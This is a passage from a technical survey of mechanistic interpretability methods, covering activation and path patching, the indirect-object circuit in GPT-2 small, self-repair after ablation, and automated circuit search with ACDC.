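Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used the same kind of swap, which they call an interchange intervention, to test a complete hypothesis about a network's algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect it first computes the sum of the first two at some location. We run it on (4, 5, 6), save the activations at that location, and insert them into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output will be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This is a much harder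 test than showing that the location matters, because the hypothesis has to predict the exact output for every such pair of inputs. Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, built on an earlier transformer called BERT. The classifier partly matched a tree-shaped logical model of the task.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their version of activation patching, causal tracing, needs no second prompt. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer, and then restored one internal state at a time to its original value.

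Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, after layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues also held the MLP layers at their corrupted values, so that a restored state could not act through them. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect.

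*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject of a prompt, and tested this by editing the weights of one such layer. The edit was necessary because restoring a hidden state shows only where information takes effect, which may not be where it originates. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the same distinction and offers a separate method for finding the parameters where a behaviour originates.

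### The procedure and its metric

These methods have since merged into a standard procedure, usually called activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
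3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value and let the model compute everything after it as usual.

The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest, such as each attention head.

A common metric is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalized effect of a patch is

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

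If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and −2 after the patch, the effect is (−2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.25. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value.

Subtracting one logit from the other cancels the contribution of any component that raises the logits of all city names equally. The logit difference also suits the residual stream because, apart from layer normalization, each component adds a fixed amount to the difference. A component's effect on a probability depends much more on what the probability was to begin with. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

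The logit difference can also be misleading. In the example above, a patch that damaged the model until it gave both cities the same logit would score (0 + 4) / 8 = 0.5, even though it carried no information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately.

Patching can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If one prompt is about the country Angela Merkel leads and the other is about the country Joe Biden leads, patching can find the components that distinguish the leaders. It will miss any component that only detects that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

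### Corrupting one part or restoring it

The procedure above, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, restores a clean activation in a corrupted run. Researchers can also do the reverse, called noising, by inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

Suppose components A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the output is either (A OR B) or (A AND B).

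| | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run (A = 1, B = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run (A = 0, B = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupt A alone (A = 0, B = 1) | 1, no change | 0, output lost |
| Restore A alone (A = 1, B = 0) | 1, output restored | 0, no change |

Two attention heads that can each do a job alone behave like an OR gate. Someone who only corrupts components one at a time would conclude that neither head matters, because the other still does the job. Someone who only restores components one at a time would make the same mistake with an AND gate, such as the "New York" neuron, which needs both words.

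Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar toy circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer fires on the combination. Corrupting any part, including either word's embedding, breaks the prediction. Restoring one part recovers the prediction only if that part is the neuron, because its restored value already contains the result of everything the clean run computed before it. A successful restoration can therefore fail to reveal essential earlier parts of a circuit.

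### The indirect-object task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used patching to trace a complete behaviour in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They chose sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A person could solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice and answering with the one left.

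The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. Across 100,000 examples, the logit of the indirect object exceeded that of the subject by 3.56 on average, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of cases. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times (e³·⁵⁶) as likely as "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test bed, reports an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent, perhaps because it requires the right name to have a higher logit than every other token, not just the other name.

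Wang and colleagues made the corrupted prompt by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name repeats, so there is no longer a single right answer. They ablated a component by setting it to its average over sentences of this kind. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that a name repeats, which the task depends on.

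### Path patching

Patching a head changes everything that later components compute from it. If the output changes, the head may have affected the logits directly or through a later head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these cases.

Suppose head A outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, head B outputs twice what it receives from A, and the logit difference is A + B, which is 1 + 2 = 3 on the clean prompt. Ordinary activation patching of A with its corrupted value lowers the logit difference to 0, because B also falls to 0. Path patching only the direct connection from A to the logits keeps B at 2, so the logit difference falls only to 2. The direct connection therefore accounts for 1 of the original 3, and the route through B accounts for the other 2.

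The method takes four runs. The first two save all activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. In the third, the researcher sets head A to its corrupted output, freezes every other head at its clean output, and records the resulting input to the chosen receiver. The receiver can be the logits or the queries, keys or values of a later head. In the fourth, the researcher runs the clean prompt again, inserts the recorded input at the receiver, and lets the model compute everything after it normally. The MLP layers are not frozen in the third run, so a "direct" connection in this work can still pass through them.

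### Working back from the answer

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. They named each head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero. They corrupted the path from each head to the logits, and the logit difference fell sharply for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. At the last position, these heads gave "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average, and the more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its logit. The researchers called them name movers. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lowered the logit of the name they attended to. The researchers speculated that these negative name movers limit the model's losses when it is wrong.

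The name movers could just as well copy "John", so something must direct them to "Mary". Using path patching into the name movers' queries, the researchers identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which they called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject). When they corrupted all four connections together, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

These heads might reduce the name movers' attention to the name "John", or to the position where "John" first appeared. The researchers distinguished between these possibilities by replacing the heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences.

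| Information from the S-inhibition heads | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated repeated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name repeated | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The entries are logit differences, so a negative number means that the model preferred "John". Reversing the position was enough to change the answer, while reversing the name was not. The researchers summarized the results as

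logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Its average error was 7 per cent of the original logit difference. The S-inhibition heads therefore mostly pass on a pointer to a place in the sentence.

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", not the first. Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace these heads' values and found four heads active at the second "John". Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend back to the first "John". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", the token after it, as induction heads would, and tracing their keys led to two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. An induction head would normally raise the logit of "went". Here its output mainly marks where the first "John" was, and Wang and colleagues did not find out how.

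| Class | Heads | Position | Attends mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Makes "went" recognizable as the token after "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that "John" repeats, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token | Second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
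| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last token | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last token | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |

Path patching into the keys of the S-inhibition heads identified heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention patterns are less clear-cut than those of the other heads in their classes. The circuit has 26 heads, including eight backup name movers, which take over when the name movers are ablated.

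### Checking the heads' roles

The researchers still used weights, mainly to check the name movers. Patching had shown that these heads raise the logit of "Mary" in the test sentences, but not that they copy names in general. The researchers took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP layer, and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, then by the unembedding matrix. The result approximates how the head would affect the logits if it attended only to the name. For all three name movers, the name itself was among the five highest logits more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The negative name movers scored 98 per cent on the same test with the sign of their OV matrix reversed.

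This is close to the copying test for attention-only models, except that the input comes from running the model's first layer instead of straight from the embedding. It covers only the copying half of what a name mover does. The evidence that the head attends to "Mary" comes from running the whole model, because the head's queries depend on several layers of earlier heads.

Wang and colleagues did not have time for the corresponding weight checks on the earlier classes of heads, including whether the duplicate-token heads' QK matrices match identical tokens and whether their OV matrices copy positions. Instead, they ran the model on 100 random tokens repeated once. The previous-token heads had the two highest scores for attending to the previous token, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 had two of the five highest induction scores. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier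 copy of the same token, but head 0.10 was not.

The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by discarding a repeated name, repeating the correct name, "Mary", as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the share of cases in which the model ranked the subject above the correct name rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. Inserting a sentence about "John" instead lowered the share to 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand why it works.

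### How the choice of prompt and metric changes the result

Zhang and Nanda repeated parts of this work and the work on facts with different settings. They restored one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted the prompt by changing only the second "John", they missed most of the name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" to random names, almost every variant of the method found all three name movers. They suggest that each corruption traces different information, and that changing the names highlights the heads that process them. But none of their searches came close to recovering the whole circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found with path patching and much inspection by hand.

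Random noise, the corruption used in causal tracing, can disrupt more than the information it is supposed to remove. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the name movers still attended mainly to one name, now "John". When they instead added noise to the embedding of the second "John", the name movers divided their attention almost evenly, 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference, compared with 1.04 after the name replacement. Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise pushes the model into states that do not occur on normal text.

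The choice between adding noise and replacing the subject also affects the evidence about facts. In GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject, where it hardly stood out. Restoring several neighbouring layers together, as Meng and colleagues did, also made the peak sharper. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, it was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. Some of this increase may come from layers that work jointly, like the inputs to an AND gate, so the peak is evidence about the window as a whole and not about any one layer.

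Using probability as the metric can hide components that hurt performance. After Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Their threshold for detecting a negative effect was −0.027, so they missed negative name mover 11.10, which scored −0.022. With the logit difference, which has no such floor, they detected both negative name movers.

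### Faithfulness, minimality and completeness

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(S) the average logit difference when everything outside the set of heads S is ablated. C∖K is the circuit without the heads in K.

- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small.
- Minimality requires that for every head v in C, some set K of other heads in C makes |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| large.
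- Completeness requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every set K of heads in C.

In the faithfulness test, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance while using about 1.1 per cent of all head and token-position pairs. But the ablations left all the MLP layers in place, and the model can't do the task without them. Ablating the first MLP layer alone reversed the sign of the logit difference, and ablating all the others together brought it down to −1.1. The circuit therefore accounts only for the attention heads, and nobody had explained what the MLP layers contributed.

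A simpler circuit was even more faithful, coming within 0.1 of the full model. It had only 13 heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers and the three less clear-cut heads. Judging by faithfulness alone would therefore mean preferring the less complete account.

Minimality checks that the extra heads contribute something. With the other three induction heads ablated, ablating head 5.5 lowered the logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97, a drop equal to 32 per cent of the model's original 3.56. The weakest heads, two of the backup name movers, changed it by only about 1 per cent. Every head passed, but the criterion is lenient because researchers can choose K, the set of other heads ablated first, to make a head appear important.

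Completeness is the most demanding of the three criteria. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits joined by an OR gate, and a researcher finds only one of them. That circuit is perfectly faithful. But if K contains all of that circuit's heads, removing K leaves the researcher's circuit empty, so it fails, while the model still succeeds by using the other circuit.

A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets K, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. When they removed random sets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the full model, the two had similar logit differences. The 13-head version matched the model noticeably less well. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing each head to widen the gap between circuit and model. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, and the 13-head circuit had gaps of similar size.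 These sets mixed heads from several classes, such as two name movers with two induction heads and a previous-token head, so the researchers couldn't tell from them what the circuit was missing.

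## Self-repair after ablation, 2022 to 2026

Wang and colleagues found eight of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit, the backup name movers, only through ablation. When they removed the three name movers, which copy "Mary" to the output, GPT-2 small still mostly scored "Mary" above the other name because other heads began to copy "Mary" instead.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the outputs of the three name movers to zero. The logit difference between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to that difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

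As with two components joined by an OR gate, ablating either group alone understates its importance. Researchers now call this kind of compensation self-repair.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They then ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt, a method called resample ablation, and repeated each ablation with 15 other prompts.

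They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top prediction, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and all later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of their usual input.

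Two responses explained the gap. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The other response came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top prediction, an effect the paper calls erasure. After the ablation, they lowered it less.

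In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Attention contributed more after early ablations, but after an ablation at layer 23 of 32, almost all the response came from weaker erasure by MLP layers rather than from other heads taking over. Compensation was also most predictable at layer 23, where 92 per cent of the variance in the later layers' response was explained.

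Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout and it still self-repairs, so dropout can't be necessary, though it might still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favor having backups.

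### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained part of the repair in GPT-2 small by working out what head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, does on ordinary text. In the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

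Much of this is visible in the head's weights. McDougall and colleagues expanded its OV circuit into a table of tokens, using the output of the first MLP layer as each token's embedding. For 84.7 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most when the head attended to it. They then set the head's query to a confident prediction of a single token. For 95.7 per cent of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own. When they deleted everything else the head does and ran the model on ordinary text, the remaining mechanism preserved 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

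Copy suppression produces self-repair without a backup component. When the name movers are ablated, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 has less to suppress and lowers the "Mary" logit less.

To measure its share, McDougall and colleagues recorded each later head's contribution to the logit difference before (x) and after (y) they ablated the name movers. The share of head c is

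(y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

The two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39 per cent of the total gain across all later heads. If that total were 2.0, for example, they would account for 0.78 of it. The backup heads worked by a different mechanism, since they had no large negative effect before the ablation.

### Measuring self-repair on ordinary text

Factual prompts and sentences about Mary and John are narrow tests. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the repair of individual heads on the kind of text the models had learned from. Their definition is

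self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

where the logit is that of the correct next token. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Resample ablation replaces its output with one from unrelated text, so its direct effect drops to about 0, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit falls by 0.8, the result is −0.3, which Rushing and Nanda regard as breakage in later components.

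They ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of The Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. They also tested smaller Pythia models, two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so for many comparisons they used only the 2 per cent of tokens where the ablated head's direct effect was highest.

Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair. On average, the repair was almost always partial, leaving a small but noticeable drop in the logit. It varied too much from token to token, even for the same head, to be described by a single figure such as 70 per cent. Repair was negligible on some tokens and exceeded the head's direct effect on others. When it exceeded the direct effect, ablating a head that favoured the right answer raised that answer's logit.

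One result was especially odd. Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair too, although no later component exists to respond to their loss. (The attention and MLP parts of a Pythia layer run side by side, so the last MLP layer doesn't read from the last attention layer.)

### Repair by normalization

The one operation left after the last layer, apart from the unembedding, is normalization. It divides the final residual stream r by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. If u is the direction that the unembedding matrix reads for the correct token, then

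logit = (r · u) / S

Suppose an ablation in the last layer changes the head's output by h, and the normalization factor becomes S′. The new logit is

(r · u + h · u) / S′ = (S/S′) × (logit + change in direct effect)

because the change in direct effect, measured with the old factor, is (h · u) / S. Subtracting the old logit gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

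If the logit is 12, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the direct effect changes by −0.5, then the first term is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore changes by −0.27, and the self-repair is −0.27 + 0.5 = 0.23. This offsets nearly half of the head's lost direct effect, though no other component has changed its output.

Much of this repair hardly affects the prediction, because normalization rescales the other logits as well. If a rival token has a logit of 9 and the head has no direct effect on it, the rival's logit rises to 9.18 while the correct token's falls to 11.73. The correct token's lead shrinks from 3 to 2.55, a loss of 0.45, compared with 0.5 without the rescaling.

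The ratio tends to exceed 1 because components that favour the same token write in similar directions. Removing one shortens the residual stream, and a replacement taken from unrelated text is unlikely to lengthen it again. For one head of Pythia-160M, among the tokens where the head mattered most, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91 per cent with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda therefore suggest either freezing the normalization factor or avoiding zero ablation.

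Across many layers and models, normalization made up for an average of about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They calculated this average after limiting each token's figure to between 0 and 100 per cent, and they advise treating it as a rough indication. They also describe the 30 per cent as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity, but their appendix supports only the description of it as a share of the direct effect.

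### Erasure neurons and iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda traced some of the remaining repair to single neurons in the final MLP layer. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3 rather than by the head's direct effect of 1, and the self-repair is 0.7. McGrath and colleagues saw this erasure in whole layers, and copy suppression has the same structure.

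A few neurons accounted for a large part of this self-repair. In Llama-7B, where the layer has 11,008 neurons, the single most helpful neuron made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. The most helpful neurons varied from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Many other neurons also shifted slightly in both directions, and these shifts largely cancelled out.

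Self-repair is puzzling because the damage it repairs never occurs in normal use. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it may be a by-product of how the layers work together. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a running guess at the next token, and each layer reduces some of the remaining error. If one head is missing, a later head can reduce the error it would have reduced.

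As evidence for the hypothesis, Rushing and Nanda fed the output of a head in GPT-2 medium back into that head's input. The head's direct effect fell in proportion to the amount they added, as it should if the head responds to what still needs doing, but other heads did the opposite. The researchers also found that the backup name movers copy names on ordinary text, and start copying in the indirect-object task when given the residual stream that the name movers read. Previous-token heads and induction heads didn't seem to be repaired at all, which counts against the hypothesis, though Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal. The hypothesis may fit the late heads that write answers better than the earlier heads that feed them.

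### Counterweights

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. In their view, the components that seem to start responding after an ablation were already responding to the ablated component, in proportion to its signal. When ablation changes that signal, the components' usual response looks like a repair.

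They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the core, they varied its activation along a scale, the dose λ:

activation = m − λΔ/2

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one. A dose of 1 leaves the model unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the value from the other statement.

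Suppose the neuron has activation 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4.

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the pair (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Value from the other statement | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | 2 |

Here, zero ablation pushes the true statement further towards "false" than the false statement itself would, even though zeroing looks like the simplest way to remove the neuron. On the false statement, it doubles the signal for the right answer.

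For every other unit r that they studied, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much it supported the right verdict at each dose. They did this by replacing its activation with the value it takes on the other statement, where they had dosed the core in the mirror-image way. The result was roughly a straight line:

support from r = own + γλ

For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, *own* was −0.33 on true statements and the slope γ was −0.73. Its support was therefore about −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at the neutral dose and 0.40 after a full swap. The negative slope makes this neuron a counterweight; a unit with a positive slope is a relay.

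Ahmad and colleagues report that 68 of the 81 units they could test follow this law, 52 of them as counterweights. A unit counted if its slope was reliably different from zero, even if a curve fitted better than a straight line. To test the shape separately, they fitted the lines at doses 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the results at ½ and −½. The predictions captured 65 to 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model, which would be unlikely if the units switched on abruptly. They acknowledge that a quadratic curve predicted the same points with about a sixth of the squared error. The response also flattened beyond a full swap. The evidence supports a smooth, roughly proportional response over the range of normal activations.

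The weights gave some independent support. The more closely the core's output direction matched the directions a unit reads, the steeper the unit's slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This comparison predicts the size of the slope but not its sign, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the indirect-object circuit, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, while the slopes of the seven heads they list as backups add up to −0.32. The test therefore mostly confirms copy suppression and provides much less evidence about the backup heads, which were the original reason for talking about repair.

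### Ablating the primary circuit first

Gong and colleagues looked for the backups directly. They ablated the three name movers, then measured how much more each remaining head mattered:

score = effect of ablating the head with the name movers gone − effect of ablating it in the intact model

They measure an effect as the variance of the changes it causes across all the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no effect.

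A toy model shows why we need two measurements. Let the output be q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 when the name movers work and 0 when they don't, and b is a backup whose activation is 1. In the intact model, the output is 1 whether or not we ablate b, so b looks like a useless component. With q at 0, ablating b lowers the output from 1 to 0. Gong and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can identify a perfectly dormant backup.

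On the real circuit, their score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best standard attribution method. Four of the eight known backups were among its top eight heads. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Normalization doesn't explain the 94 per cent result, since freezing it raised that figure to 98 per cent.

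However, the real backups already contribute 0.57 in the intact model, so they are not dormant in the sense of the proof. A simple correlation between each head's activity and that of the name movers ranked the backups correctly 93 per cent of the time without any ablation. The evidence is also weaker outside this circuit, where the score correlated positively with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

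### How far the two accounts conflict

*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes dormant heads that ablation activates, while *Every Ablation Is a Dose* denies that ablation activates anything. The measurements differ less than the descriptions do. As Gong and colleagues removed more of the name mover heads, the backup heads contributed more. A roughly proportional response would produce the same pattern.

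The two papers focus on different kinds of repair, which the definition of self-repair does not distinguish. In the table, an early component supports the right answer, and ablation reduces its dose from 1 to 0. The later component follows the straight-line law, with a slope of −0.7 in the first two rows.

| Later component | Early support | Later support, before → after | Total, before → after | Drop | Drop if both are ablated |
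|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser (own = 0) | 1 | −0.7 → 0 | 0.3 → 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Backup (own = 0.7) | 1 | 0 → 0.7 | 1 → 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| None | 0.3 | none | 0.3 → 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Ahmad and colleagues say that ablation releases an opposition already present in the intact model. This describes the eraser but not the backup, which has the same slope and never opposes the answer. The real backups are closer to the second case, since they favour "Mary" even while the name movers work. Both cases fit the law because *own* can take any value, so a negative slope alone doesn't show that a backup was opposing the answer.

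Gong and colleagues' score has the opposite bias. Ablating the backup in the table has no effect before the initial ablation and a large effect after it, so the backup scores high. Ablating the eraser has less effect after the initial ablation than before, so the eraser scores low, although it accounts for just as much self-repair. The score suits a search for backups, but it would leave out heads like 10.7, one of the two negative name movers that together supplied 39 per cent of the repair in McDougall and colleagues' measurements.

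Researchers mainly disagree about whether one explanation covers all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the response they examined, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent. Both figures could be right, because replacing one normal activation with another doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. If so, counterweights don't explain all the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured.

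Uneven doses might explain some of the noise in their results. In the indirect-object task, mean ablation pushed head 9.6 outside its normal range of doses on 40 per cent of prompt pairs, and head 9.9 on only 8 per cent. But a dose is defined only for a pair of prompts with opposite answers, and ordinary text from The Pile doesn't come in such pairs. So the explanation is still a conjecture for that text, where self-repair looked most irregular.

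### Interpreting a small ablation effect

Ablating the early component lowers the total by 0.3 in every row of the table, so we can't determine from a small drop which row applies. The drop shows only that the rest of the model can produce nearly the same total without the component, on those prompts and with that replacement value.

Measuring the direct effect separates the last row from the other two, and ablating both components then separates the eraser from the backup. With an eraser, the early component makes little net difference to the intact model's output, as the small drop after ablation suggests. With a backup, the small drop is misleading because the early component supplies the whole output in the intact model.

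Measuring direct effects is less useful for components that act mainly through later ones, such as the S-inhibition heads. Rushing and Nanda's definition of self-repair doesn't cover the repair of these indirect effects, and they call this a strong limitation of their work. A component with no direct effect and no ablation effect could also be a backup for another component that nobody has ablated.

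Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about what this means for finding circuits. They argue that a search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and that importance is so unevenly distributed that partial repair will seldom change which components are judged important. That seems right for ordinary text on average. But researchers usually look for circuits in narrow tasks, and in the indirect-object task, ablating all three heads that write the answer reduced the model's logit difference by only 11 per cent. A search that discards components with small effects could easily discard those heads.

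## Automated circuit search and gradient approximations, 2023 to 2025

Wang and colleagues chose each patching experiment by hand, using the result of one to choose the next. An exhaustive search would avoid these choices, but it needs a separate run of the model for every connection. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. There are so many because every component takes as input the sum of the embedding and all earlier components' outputs. A head in the last layer takes input from the embedding and from the 13 components (12 heads and an MLP layer) in each of the 11 earlier layers, which makes 144 sources. It uses each source three times, for its queries, keys and values, so it has 432 incoming connections.

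Patching smaller units requires many more runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count each neuron at each position of a 1,024-token prompt as a separate unit, which gives 2.7 billion units in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Even at 100 runs a second, patching every unit for just one pair of prompts would take about ten months.

### Removing connections one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher still chooses the task, the prompts and the size of the components. ACDC then starts with the whole model and removes connections:

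1. Begin at the output and work back towards the input, one component at a time.
2. For each connection into that component, replace the value it carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further this moves the predictions from those of the intact model. If the increase is below a threshold τ, leave the connection corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.

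The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the intact and the pruned model assign to each token. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and positive otherwise.

Because removed connections stay corrupted, ACDC handles backups better than testing each connection separately does. If two active heads feed an OR gate, separate tests would discard both. ACDC removes the first head it tests, then keeps the second because removing it as well would change the output. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a toy transformer, where ACDC kept one of the two inputs and a gradient-based method kept neither. Which input ACDC keeps depends only on the order of testing.

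The threshold determines the circuit's size. One test case was a four-layer attention-only model that predicts the next variable name in a docstring, the comment that describes a Python function. Heimersheim and Janiak had already found a circuit for this task by hand.

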